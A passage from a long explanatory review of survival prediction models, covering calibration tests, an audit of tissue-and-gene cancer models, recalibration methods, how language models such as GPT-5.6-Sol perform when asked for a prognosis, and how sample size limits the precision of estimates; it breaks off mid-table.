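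to a total. In the example, the model predicts 90, 80 and 70 deaths and the groups have 40, 30 and 20, so the total is 278 + 156 + 119 = 553. With three groups, a calibrated model would exceed 3.8 only about 5% of the time. Analysts convert the total into a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the model were calibrated, and usually reject calibration when it is below 0.05.

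A model can pass this test at one year and fail it at five. D-calibration tests the whole curve instead. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail. For each patient who died, the analyst reads the predicted survival probability at the time of death from that patient's curve. If the curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their curve is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on. The paper gives the example of four cancer patients who died when their curves had fallen to 85%, 60%, 30% and 13%, which puts one death in each quarter of the probability range, as expected. A patient last seen alive when their curve was at 40% will die at some lower level, so the analyst divides that patient's count among the intervals below 40%.

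The two calibration tests can disagree. In a comparison by Haider and colleagues on eight datasets, one type of Cox model passed D-calibration for patients with brain tumours but failed 1-calibration at all five times tested. The Kaplan-Meier estimate passed D-calibration with the highest possible p-value on every dataset, although it gives every patient the same survival curve.

The integrated Brier score measures prediction error and has no passing threshold. A forecaster who knew every outcome would score 0, and predicting 50% for everyone at all times scores 0.25. No prediction scores better on average than the true probabilities, so the score is useful for comparing models even though it mixes discrimination and calibration.

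With enough data, a calibration test rejects a model for even a small error, so the p-value doesn't measure the size of the error. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt a published Cox model of hard-drive failure using about 18,000 drives. It had a C-index of 0.96 and failed D-calibration with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶. Yet at three years it predicted that 12.4% of drives would fail, and 14.6% did. At one and two years the average error was just over one percentage point. The researchers tested the model on the drives they had used to fit it, so its errors on new drives could be larger.

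A badly calibrated model can pass a calibration test when there is little data. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) introduces new calibration tests and acknowledges that most models may pass one or more of them while being insufficiently calibrated. The 2024 guide cites early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which for survival usually means that many deaths.

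### An audit of models that combine tissue images and gene data

Some recent cancer models combine microscope images of tumour tissue with measurements of gene activity. Their developers have mostly reported only the C-index. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (Ghawami, 2026) tested whether the survival probabilities from such models are calibrated.

The first experiment used 1,004 patients with breast cancer, of whom 149 died during follow-up. Ghawami divided them into five parts, called folds, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set. Each test set therefore had about 200 patients and 30 deaths. Ghawami checked 1-calibration at the median time of death among the patients who died, about 42 months. The results below allow for the large number of statistical tests, some of which would reject calibration by chance.

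| Model | Average C-index | Folds where the test rejected calibration |
|---|---|---|
| SurvPath | 0.669 | 4 of 5 |
| MCAT | 0.645 | 5 of 5 |
| MMP | 0.598 | 3 of 5 |

SurvPath and MCAT underestimated survival among patients whose predicted chance of surviving was 40% to 70%.

The second experiment covered 11 models and five types of cancer, which added 275 tests. Across both experiments, 166 of 290 tests rejected calibration. The best ranking was MCAT's for brain tumours, with a C-index of 0.817, but MCAT failed the calibration test there in all five folds. A model that used only gene data failed in 1 of 25 folds but ranked patients poorly. Its low failure rate is less impressive because a model can pass a calibration test easily by giving everyone a similar probability, as the Kaplan-Meier estimate did.

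Ghawami ran several controls to check the method. An ordinary Cox model using 20 genes from the same breast cancer patients passed, as it should have, but only narrowly (p = 0.08). When Ghawami shuffled SurvPath's predictions among the patients in one fold, the test correctly rejected them (p = 0.0001), but they passed D-calibration. Ghawami attributes this pass to the models' coarse curves, which have only four or five distinct values, and left D-calibration out of the audit.

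The main caveat is that Ghawami had to reconstruct each patient's survival curve in the second experiment, because it used risk scores that other researchers had already calculated. He did this by raising a shared baseline curve to the power exp(risk score − median risk score). This Cox formula assumes that hazards are proportional and that adding 1 to the score multiplies the hazard by 2.7. A score on another scale could rank patients just as well and still produce the wrong curves. Ghawami confirmed that the reconstruction works for a Cox model, but that doesn't show it works for the other models.

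The first experiment is meant to avoid this problem by using curves from the models themselves. But the paper's methods section describes the same reconstruction for every model except SurvPath, while its discussion treats all three models' curves as their own output. SurvPath's failures in four of five folds are therefore the clearest evidence that a model's own probabilities were wrong.

With so few deaths, the tests can miss real errors and can also reject well-calibrated models. For uterine cancer, only 5 of 55 tests rejected calibration, but each fold had only about 15 deaths, so the models may have been well calibrated or the tests may have missed the errors. Ghawami also found that with 15 to 37 deaths, the test rejects a perfectly calibrated model 17% to 21% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A 20% rate would produce about 58 false rejections in 290 tests, far fewer than the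 166 observed. The tests aren't independent, because many models were tested on the same patients, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. The audit is good evidence that miscalibration is common among these models, but it is weak evidence about any single fold and doesn't measure the typical error in percentage points.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a model ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities, an analyst can often correct the probabilities without retraining it. Platt scaling does this with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

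corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × predicted probability)))

The analyst chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of patients whose data weren't used to train the model. In the example with three groups, a = −0.1 and b = 4.9 turn predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% into 60%, 71% and 80%. As long as b is positive, a higher prediction always gives a higher corrected probability, so the ranking stays the same.

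Ghawami applied Platt scaling to the three breast cancer models, using the other four folds to correct each test fold. The number of folds that failed fell from five to two for MCAT, from five to one for SurvPath, and from four to three for MMP. These counts don't allow for the number of tests, which is why SurvPath and MMP start with one more failure than in the table. MCAT's integrated Brier score improved from 0.311 to 0.219, while MMP's got slightly worse. The C-index didn't change for any of the models.

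Part of the improvement is expected because Ghawami fitted the correction at the same time point he used for the test. He applied it to the rest of the curve but didn't check whether it was right at one year or five years. Isotonic regression is more flexible, allowing any correction that keeps patients in order, but with it all three models still failed the test in four of five folds. Each correction was fitted to only about 360 patients, so it probably followed chance patterns in their outcomes.

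*Isotonic Survival Regression* (Jain, Zhang and Bates, 2026) adapts isotonic regression to whole survival curves, for use with deep Cox models such as DeepSurv. The method sets some patients aside for the correction and estimates a survival value for each of them at each time. With complete follow-up, this value would be 1 for a patient still alive and 0 for one who had died. A patient who left early roughly counts as a fraction of a survivor, much as the clinic's lost patient counted as two thirds of one, with an adjustment for how likely such patients were to leave. Because these values are very noisy for individual patients, the method then finds the set of curves closest to them that never rise over time and never give a patient with a higher risk score a better chance of survival.

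Jain and colleagues prove that with enough data, the corrected probabilities are calibrated if either the original survival model or the model of who leaves follow-up is right. This holds even if the network ranks some patients wrongly. The result also requires that, among patients with the same recorded features, those who leave follow-up face the same later risk as those who stay.

The improvement on real data was modest. Jain and colleagues used records of about 10,000 cancer patients to predict how long they would live without their disease getting worse. The average departure from perfect D-calibration fell from 6.7 to 5.4 percentage points for a model that used pathology reports, and from 3.7 to 3.5 for one that used gene activity. The integrated Brier score improved by only 0.002 in each case, less than the reported uncertainty. A simpler version of the recalibration, which ignored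 censored patients, made calibration worse for both models.

All these methods need patients with known outcomes, ideally from the hospital that will use the model. They may also need repeating. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that the calibration of the established scores drifts, so researchers periodically re-estimate or recalibrate them.

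### Why researchers favour the C-index

Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, surveyed 92 papers on survival models published between 2023 and 2025. Harrell's C-index, the most common version of the concordance index, appeared in 62 of them, D-calibration in nine and 1-calibration in one. The survey focused on machine learning, but medical researchers often omit calibration too. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* reviewed 71 studies and found that all but one reported an AUC, while 30 did not report calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, described calibration as a critical weakness of predictive analytics.

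The C-index is practical because it works even for a model that outputs only a risk score, with no baseline or probabilities. It is also a single familiar number, so new results are easy to compare with old ones, and reviewers expect to see it. Lillelund and colleagues also consider the argument that models with a better C-index often do better on other measures. They reply that good ranking doesn't guarantee good probabilities, and cite DeepSurv's poor results on calibration and error when researchers tested it again. Dening and colleagues found that choosing a model's settings by the C-index can also make its probabilities worse than they need to be.

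For some decisions, though, only the ranking matters. Haider and colleagues give the example of a single donor liver that should go to the patient who would otherwise die first. A model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% for patients whose true chances are 60%, 70% and 80% would still lead to the right choice. The same applies when a hospital wants to give 50 places in a monitoring programme to the 50 patients at highest risk. In these cases, the C-index is a sensible main measure, and recalibration would not change which patients are chosen.

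Even then, the ranking has to be for the right period. Haider and colleagues show two predicted curves that cross, so one patient has the worse outlook at 20 months and the other at 30 months. A single ranking would not show this change.

The argument for ranking doesn't extend to decisions that each patient makes separately. A patient deciding whether to accept a harsh treatment or move to a hospice isn't competing with others for a place. They might reasonably choose differently if their chance of surviving is 70% rather than 20%, and they can't learn that chance from knowing that they rank above another patient.

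### Calibrated averages and one patient's number

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the average observed risk. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too close together overall. Moderate calibration requires that predicted and observed risk match at every level of predicted risk, so that 64% of the patients given a 64% chance of survival do survive. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient features.

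Moderate calibration is a useful standard, and according to the review, it is enough to ensure that decisions based on the model don't do harm. But in the example with three groups, predicting 70% for everyone meets the standard, even though it is 10 percentage points too high for one group and 10 too low for another.

D-calibration doesn't solve this, because it also pools patients with different survival curves. A model that passes the D-calibration test can still be too optimistic for men and too pessimistic for women. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) explicitly targets calibration across the whole population rather than for each kind of patient.

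Testing men and women separately would reveal that error. An analyst can then check older women, then older women with diabetes, but each smaller group has fewer deaths to test against. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of patient, but the breast cancer data in Ghawami's audit contained 149 deaths.

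## Asking a language model for a prognosis

Patients can describe their illness to a chatbot and ask how long they are likely to live. The language model behind the chatbot may well answer with a survival probability without using a formula, though nobody has fitted it to the outcomes of similar patients. This zero-shot estimate differs from the output of a fine-tuned language model, which has learned from recorded deaths, and from the result of a clinical calculator, which someone can check against the formula.

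### What the number can rest on

In August 2024, Microsoft Copilot answered a parent whose son had stage 4 osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that had spread. *Communicating With Children With Cancer* reproduces the reply, which gave a five-year survival rate of around 27% for people with metastatic osteosarcoma. Copilot didn't adjust this group figure for anything about the boy except the stage of his cancer, and it advised the parent to ask the boy's doctor for a more personal assessment.

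With more details, a language model can try to adjust a survival estimate to the patient. Its training text is likely to include survival statistics by stage, trial results, treatment guidelines and reports of individual cases. For the 70-year-old with affected lymph nodes, it might start from a published figure for cancers that have reached the nodes and lower it because of the patient's age. This is a reasonable way to make a rough estimate, but no one has fitted the size of the adjustment to data, and the published figure may come from patients treated ten years ago or in another country.

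A reply of "64%" doesn't show how the model arrived at that figure, and a written explanation can't establish it either. Barman and colleagues found that language models often reached correct sums through incorrect working, and a prognosis has no answer key that would expose a mismatch between the answer and the working.

Changing one fact about the patient is more informative. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* describes a test in which GPT-5 received the same invented patient data twice, once with a scan of a small brain haemorrhage and once with a scan of a large one. It gave a higher risk for the large haemorrhage, so the scan affected the estimate. Checking whether the risk rose by the right amount would require outcomes from real patients.

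### Survival curves from GPT-5.6-Sol

The most thorough test so far is *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft Research and cancer specialists. It covers lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer in two American cohorts. In MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, survival time starts on the date a laboratory sequenced the patient's tumour. In the other cohort, drawn from the private records of the Providence hospital network, it starts with the first drug treatment. The test sets contained about 5,000 patients from MSK-CHORD and 18,000 from Providence.

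The researchers turned each patient's recorded values into a short description of details such as age, stage, spread and gene mutations. They asked the language model to explain its reasoning and then give the probability of survival at 21 points, every six months from 0 to 10 years. After testing nine OpenAI models on separate patients, they chose the July 2026 version of GPT-5.6-Sol for the main results. They compared it with random survival forests trained separately for each cancer and cohort on the same kinds of information.

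The main measure was the censored mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual survival time over all patients. For censored patients, the researchers replaced the actual time with an estimate from the Kaplan-Meier curve of the training patients, capped at 30 years or the longest follow-up in the training data, whichever was shorter.

| Cohort and cancer | Average error, forest | Average error, GPT-5.6-Sol |
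|---|---|---|
| MSK-CHORD, lung | 2.16 years | 2.35 years |
| MSK-CHORD, prostate | 6.58 years | 5.52 years |
| Providence, lung | 4.32 years | 4.70 years |
| Providence, pancreatic | 2.77 years | 2.93 years |
| Providence, colorectal | 6.54 years | 7.71 years |

These are good results for a model that was not trained on either cohort. GPT-5.6-Sol came within 10% of the forest for lung cancer in both cohorts and for pancreatic cancer in Providence. Memorised records are unlikely to explain the results, because the Providence data have never been public.

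The errors are still large for an individual. In the MSK-CHORD lung cancer test set, the average time to death or last contact was only 2.5 years, so an average error of more than two years leaves a patient with little idea of how long they will live. The forest's errors were similarly large, which suggests that most of the error comes from the difficulty of predicting survival from these records.

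The language model's lower error for prostate cancer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% intervals for the two models overlap. Also, about 65% of the men were still alive at last contact, so most of the "actual" survival times are estimates. The language model also had a lower error for breast cancer in Providence, where 84% of the patients were alive at last contact. The researchers warn that the cap on substitute times compresses the errors in that group, so the true errors are probably larger.

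GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients less accurately than the forest did for every cancer in both cohorts. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its C-index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. A model can have a smaller error in years and still rank patients less accurately. For example, if two patients live for 2 and 6 years, predictions of 4.5 and 3.5 years are each wrong by 2.5 years and put the patients in the wrong order. Predictions of 7 and 11 years put them in the right order, although each is wrong by 5 years.

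### Calibration and long survival

The paper is inconsistent about whether the language model's survival curves were calibrated. According to the results section, they failed the D-calibration test for every cancer in both cohorts, but the discussion describes them as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The supplementary table supports the results section, since all ten p-values for GPT-5.6-Sol are 0.01 or lower. The forests passed six of the ten tests, including those for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD.

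Because the test sets were large, even a fairly small error could cause a failure. The average curves show more clearly what went wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol's curves matched the observed ones well for about the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, then mostly fell too low, so the model was too pessimistic about long survival.

Some of the error in predicted survival times comes from the design of the test. The researchers calculated each patient's expected survival from the area under the ten-year curve, which can't exceed ten years even if the model gives a 100% chance of survival throughout. For a man whose actual or substitute survival time is 18 years, the error is therefore at least 8 years. But this limit doesn't explain why the curves were too low before year 10. The model may have relied on published figures for patients who had older treatments, though the researchers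 didn't test this explanation.

A random forest trained on one hospital's cohort can learn how long patients there tend to live. The language model is given only the patient's description, so it cannot correct for a hospital whose patients live unusually long.

### Which facts the estimates depended on

The researchers repeated the lung cancer test with one category of facts at a time to find out which information mattered. In MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 2.39 years when it was given only the stage and whether the disease had progressed, compared with 2.35 years when it was given the full record. When it was given only whether the patient had been treated before, the error was 3.00 years.

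With only stage and progression, GPT-5.6-Sol and the forest both had a C-index of 0.70. The language model gained less from the remaining facts, which raised its C-index to 0.72 and the forest's to 0.76. The difference in gains was smaller in Providence, where the extra facts raised the language model's C-index from 0.62 to 0.71 and the forest's from 0.64 to 0.75.

We would expect this pattern if the language model started from published survival rates by stage and adjusted them modestly. The pattern doesn't prove that it did, because the forest also depended heavily on stage in MSK-CHORD without being given any published survival rates.

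### Repeating the question and rewording it

GPT-5.6-Sol gave fairly stable answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran it three times on MSK-CHORD, and the standard deviation of a patient's predicted survival time averaged 0.23 years, or about 12 weeks. The C-index for each cancer hardly changed between runs. GPT-5 was similarly consistent in *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, where the standard deviation of repeated risk estimates for the same patient averaged about 2 percentage points.

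This variation is small compared with the errors, so averaging several answers to the same question would do little to improve the prognosis. Getting nearly the same number twice doesn't confirm that it is accurate.

Rewording the question can matter much more. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on hospital discharge summaries from patients with 11 types of cancer. Of the 5,666 test records, 16% belonged to patients who died within 90 days. The model had to choose between a word for survival and a word for death. Its risk score was the probability it gave the word for death, divided by the total probability it gave both words.

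| Prompt | Average share predicted to die | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 69% | 0.83 |
| Different wording, same summary | 36% | 0.86 |
| The same, plus five random patients and their outcomes | 18% | 0.81 |
| The same, plus five similar patients and their outcomes | 18% | 0.82 |

Changing only the wording of the prompt nearly halved the share of patients predicted to die. Adding example patients brought that share close to the true 16% but made the ranking slightly worse, and similar patients helped no more than random ones. The model's score for a new patient also tended to rise when more of the randomly chosen examples had died.

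The scores ranked patients well but were poor probabilities. With the better wording and no examples, the Brier score was 0.227, worse than the roughly 0.13 from giving every patient the overall death rate for their type of cancer. Predicting death only when the score was at least 0.998 gave the most correct predictions, whereas the best cut-off for calibrated probabilities would be about 0.5. The scores compared possible next words, so a score of 99% meant that "death" was by far the more likely word and did not imply that 99 of 100 such patients died.

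A commercial chatbot that wrote its probabilities as numbers showed the same sensitivity. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage and asked for the patient's risk of dying in hospital. They used GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 with four prompts. About 20% of the patients died.

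The published accuracy figures show that the model gave 54% of patients a risk of at least 50% in response to a plain request. The share was 46% with a request for step-by-step reasoning, 69% with examples of earlier patients and 44% with both. All the example patients had died, which may explain why examples on their own raised the estimates so much.

The researchers did no formal calibration test and caution against reading their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. However, a lower bound on the average predicted risk does provide such evidence. If 44% of patients had a predicted risk of at least 50%, the average was at least 22%, even if everyone else had a predicted risk of zero. For the prompt with examples only, the average was at least 34%. All four prompts therefore overestimated the number of deaths, at least one of them by a wide margin.

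The researchers also submitted the data for all 435 patients in a single table with each prompt. ChatGPT may have judged each patient separately, or it may have made up a scoring rule and applied it to the whole table. The column of probabilities it returned would look the same either way.

### Comparisons with models fitted to outcomes

Two other studies compared language models with established prediction methods. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers patients discharged from hospital after a heart attack. *Traditional Cox regression outperforms large language models in predicting long-term progression* (2026) covers liver cancer, and its outcome was disease progression or death, whichever came first. The table lists both with the brain haemorrhage and discharge summary studies.

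| Outcome | Tested on | Language model | Fitted model | Ranking, language model vs fitted model | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after brain haemorrhage | 435 patients | GPT-5.3 Instant | Boosted trees | AUC 0.86–0.87 vs 0.91 | No formal test |
| Death within a year of a heart attack | 2,758 patients | Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3 8B | Neural network from Sweden | C-index 0.65 and 0.56 vs 0.72 | Reported for the fitted network only |
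| Liver cancer progression or death within two years | 173 patients | DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and QwQ-32B | Cox model | AUC 0.58, 0.46 and 0.51 vs 0.81 | Reported for the Cox model only |
| Death within 90 days of leaving hospital with cancer | 5,666 records | Qwen3-8B | Text classifiers | No significant difference | Brier score 0.227 for the language model |

The brain haemorrhage comparison is fair in one important respect, because the boosted trees and ChatGPT had the same 18 facts. But the trees had also learned from 1,016 other patients at the same three hospitals, an advantage that a chatbot user can't give the model.

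The heart attack study is less useful as a guide to current systems. Both language models were small and are now old, and their risk estimates were limited to 11 values between 0 and 1. They were also given discharge records, while the neural network used 21 recorded values, so the inputs differed as well as the models. Llama-3 classified 81% of patients correctly, more than either of the other models but less than the 83% that would have been correct if every patient had been predicted to survive. It identified only 11% of the patients who died.

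The liver cancer results need even more caution. The researchers ran the language models on a MacBook Air, which doesn't have enough memory for the full versions of DeepSeek R1 and V3, so they probably used much smaller versions. DeepSeek R1's one-year AUC was 0.81 for the patients used to build the Cox model but only 0.58 for the other patients. A language model that hadn't trained on either group should do about equally well on both. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. The 36-month results are even less reliable, since only three patients in each group were still progression-free by then.

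The fitted models mostly do better in these comparisons, but several of the language models were already weak when the studies were published. *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of newer language models, challenges the assumption that they are generally worse at clinical prediction than locally trained models. GPT-5.6-Sol's survival estimates support that challenge on error in years but not on how well they rank patients. GPT-5.6-Sol is the newest model in any of these studies, so the results don't measure how well models released since July 2026 would do.

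### When no fitted model is available

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues see zero-shot estimates as most useful where a fitted model is unavailable or impractical to build. The discharge summary study partly supports this. Qwen3-8B, given no recorded outcomes, ranked patients about as well as classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 records per cancer type. A hospital with few past cases could use such a ranking to decide which patients to call first after discharge. Zhan and colleagues add that any such use would require calibration on the hospital's own data.

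A model fitted to patients elsewhere isn't always a safe alternative. The Swedish network in the heart attack study was trained on more than 100,000 patients, but in an American hospital it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. It still ranked patients by risk better than the language models did, and a hospital could measure its error and correct it.

The case for zero-shot estimates is weakest for rare diseases, where fitted models are most likely to be missing. If a disease has too few patients to fit a model, researchers have probably published little about survival for a language model to learn from, and there will be too few outcomes to check its estimates against. GPT-5.6-Sol's results come from five common cancers with a large literature, so they don't show that it would do as well for a cancer with a few dozen published cases.

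Often a suitable formula exists but the patient or doctor doesn't know about it. In that case, a language model would be more useful if it found and ran a calculator for that formula, because someone could then trace where the answer came from.

Without such a source, a precise number can mislead. "You have a 38% chance of surviving five years" sounds as if it was calculated for this patient, but the model might have given 50% if the question had been worded differently. The errors described above tended to be pessimistic. GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated long survival, ChatGPT overestimated deaths after brain haemorrhage, and Qwen3-8B predicted death far too often when given no examples. A patient who believes a figure that is too low might refuse a worthwhile treatment, and a family might agree too soon to stop intensive care.

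Refusing to give any figure also has a drawback, because some patients want one to make plans. A better answer would give a range, identify the group that the figure describes and list the facts that could change it. Copilot's reply about osteosarcoma gave no range, but it did name the group and mention response to treatment and general health as reasons why the outcome could differ.

### What patients ask and how they use the answers

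*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* cites an online survey in which 21.2% of respondents had used a chatbot for health information. CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* that OpenAI has announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, which can give the chatbot far more detail than a typed question. That detail could improve an estimate, but it could also make a rough estimate seem specific to the patient.

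Researchers have mostly evaluated patient-facing answers by having experts grade them. For *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues put 53 questions about lung cancer prognosis to five public chatbots in April 2026. Five health professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Chatbot | Answers rated safe |
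|---|---|
| Gemini | 91% |
| ChatGPT | 79% |
| Copilot | 77% |
| Doubao | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 62% |

Only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Each chatbot answered each question once, so the study can't show how often asking again would change the rating.

The raters judged 64 of the 265 answers unsafe. Thirteen of these were too definite about the patient's prognosis or chance of a cure, and 10 gave wrong or unsupported figures. Another 17 took too little account of individual differences or left out safeguards. Others played down symptoms that require urgent attention, such as coughing up blood. The raters judged 13% of answers to questions about survival time and survival rates unsafe, compared with 38% for questions about recurrence and spread.

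Answers were rated unsafe for faults ranging from making a definite survival prediction to not mentioning that a chatbot shouldn't replace a doctor's advice, so not all of the 24% that failed were likely to cause harm. The questions were general, in English, and didn't include a patient's medical history, so the ratings don't measure the accuracy of a prognosis for a particular person.

Chatbots may also lose information when they put a probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) measured how well language models explain likelihoods in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 did very well, with a calibration score of 0.96, but most other models were poorly calibrated. Every model, including GPT-5.4, scored 0.40 or less at conveying how uncertain an estimate was. So even when a chatbot describes an estimate accurately, a patient may not learn how far to trust it.

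How patients use these answers is much less clear. In interviews for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, every participant preferred a health professional's advice about their cancer to a chatbot's, though they generally saw less need to consult a professional about minor matters, such as a small side effect. Preferences stated in an interview may not predict what someone does after a bad scan result when no doctor is available.

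The doctors in training interviewed for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* thought that patients should decide whether to hear an estimate, and some worried that learning of a short prognosis could harm people early in an illness. A chatbot user who asks directly for a prognosis has made that choice, but someone who uploads a scan report to have the medical terms explained could be given a survival figure without asking for one.

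Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether patients understood, trusted or acted on the answers. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who ask a chatbot about their prognosis and record what they remember of the chatbot's answer, whether they discuss it with their doctor and whether it changes their treatment.

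## Few observed deaths and incomplete follow-up

Models fitted to patients' outcomes mostly ranked patients better than language models given no outcomes, but a fitted model's accuracy is limited by the records used to fit it. Clinical records often contain few deaths, and many patients leave before their outcome is known. More data of the same kind can make estimates more precise when there are few deaths, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when patients leave because they are dying.

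### Why deaths matter more than patients

A model can learn far more about who is at high risk from a study of 400 patients in which 200 die than from a study of 10,000 patients in which 20 die.

A model learns that a feature is dangerous by comparing the hazards of patients with and without it. If d₁ patients with the feature die and d₂ patients without it die, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly

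√(1/d₁ + 1/d₂)

The formula for the confidence interval uses the number of deaths in each group, not the number of patients. Suppose two studies each estimate a hazard ratio of 2 for patients with a feature compared with patients without it, and the deaths in each study split evenly between the groups. With 10 deaths in each group, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 4.8, so the feature might be protective. With 100 deaths in each group, it runs from 1.5 to 2.6.

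The larger study measures average survival precisely, at 99.8% plus or minus 0.1 percentage points if follow-up is complete. But 20 deaths are too few to learn much about how risk differs between patients.

*Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* therefore treats the effective sample size of survival data as roughly the number of events. It also describes an old rule of thumb that requires at least 10 events for every weight the analyst considers. One feature may need several weights; tumour grade, for example, needs two because it has three levels. By this rule, the 149 deaths in the breast cancer data from Ghawami's audit would support about 14 weights, far fewer than the genes a laboratory can measure.

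### The precision of a 60% survival estimate

If n patients all have complete follow-up and a share S survives, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/n). For an estimate of 60%, this gives:

| Patients | Deaths | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | ±3 points |
| 31 (the 1,000 divided evenly into 32 groups) | about 12 | ±17 points |

Five yes-or-no features produce 32 groups. A hospital would need about 33,000 patients to get a margin of error of 3 percentage points in every group. Real features don't divide patients evenly, either. If each of the five occurs in 20% of patients, independently of the others, only one patient in 3,125 has all five.

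Incomplete follow-up widens the margin of error further. Suppose half of the 100 patients joined only two and a half years before the study ended. With a constant hazard, the margin for five-year survival grows from 10 percentage points to 12.

### Borrowing strength from other patients

A Cox model uses all 1,000 patients to estimate one baseline and five weights, instead of dividing the patients into 32 separate groups. A 50-year-old whose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes therefore provides evidence about the effect of spread in 80-year-olds too.

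*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much this helps. It calculates the number of similar patients each prediction is effectively based on, assuming the model is correct. With five evenly divided features and six numbers to estimate, that is roughly 1,000/6, or 167 patients instead of 31. The margin of error falls from 17 points to about 7. Patients with unusual combinations of values have a smaller effective sample size, because fewer people in the data resemble them.

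The gain depends on the assumption that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same amount in everyone. Suppose a mutation doubles the hazard in patients whose cancer hasn't spread and has no effect in those whose cancer has. A model with one weight for spread and one for the mutation can't fit both effects. If the four combinations of spread and mutation are weighted equally, the model estimates that the mutation multiplies every patient's hazard by about 1.4.

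| Patients | True five-year survival | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No spread, no mutation | 80% | 77% |
| No spread, mutation | 64% | 69% |
| Spread, no mutation | 60% | 65% |
| Spread, mutation | 60% | 54% |

These errors of 3 to 6 points would remain even with a million patients. With 100 patients, they would be smaller than the random error, so the simple model would still be a sensible choice. The same trade-off explains why the Cox model did best in Rossi and colleagues' smallest simulated samples.

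### How many patients a model needs

Ten events per weight is a crude rule because it ignores how strongly the features predict the outcome. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, summarise the criteria that have largely replaced it in their own work, which appeared earlier in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. A dataset should be large enough to meet all three:

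- The estimate of the overall risk is within 5 percentage points of the truth.
- Overfitting exaggerates the differences between patients only slightly. In new patients, the differences in the linear predictor should be at least 0.9 times as large as the model claims.
- The model's apparent fit, measured by a version of R², exceeds its true fit by no more than 0.05.

Their worked case is a model for the risk that breast cancer returns within five years. It has six weights and an expected C-index of 0.70, which corresponds to an R² of 0.14 on the Cox-Snell scale. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) writes out the overfitting criterion for yes-or-no outcomes, and the same formula reproduces the result here. With p weights and a shrinkage factor s of 0.9, the number of patients is

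n = p / ((s − 1) × ln(1 − R²/s)) = 6 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.14/0.9)) = 355

At the expected rate of recurrence and length of follow-up, 355 women would have about 126 recurrences, or 21 per weight. Sixty recurrences would have been enough under the old rule. A model with 30 weights and the same R² would need 1,775 women and about 630 recurrences.

Strong predictors reduce the number of patients and events needed to develop a model. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, gives an example of a model with 19 weights and an R² of 0.356. It needs 488 patients and 91 events, which is fewer than five events per weight.

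These criteria limit overfitting on average across possible samples. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examines a case in which 300 patients are enough to meet that limit. Overfitting still varied widely between samples of 300, as did the predicted risk for a patient whose true risk was 27%. A research team has only one sample, so it can't know whether its model is more overfitted than average.

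### Enough data for one patient

Riley and colleagues' newer method calculates the uncertainty for each individual before anyone fits the model. For a patient with values x, the variance of the estimated log hazard is

x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

where the matrix I describes how much information the average patient adds. The margin therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of patients and is wider for patients with unusual values. Censoring enters through I, because a patient with a short follow-up adds less information.

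The researchers estimated I for the breast cancer model from the records of 220 women, 78 of whom had a recurrence. They looked at the minimum sample size of 355 and at a sample size of 920, which they chose to keep the interval within 20 percentage points for women with a true risk of 30% or less.

| | 355 women | 920 women |
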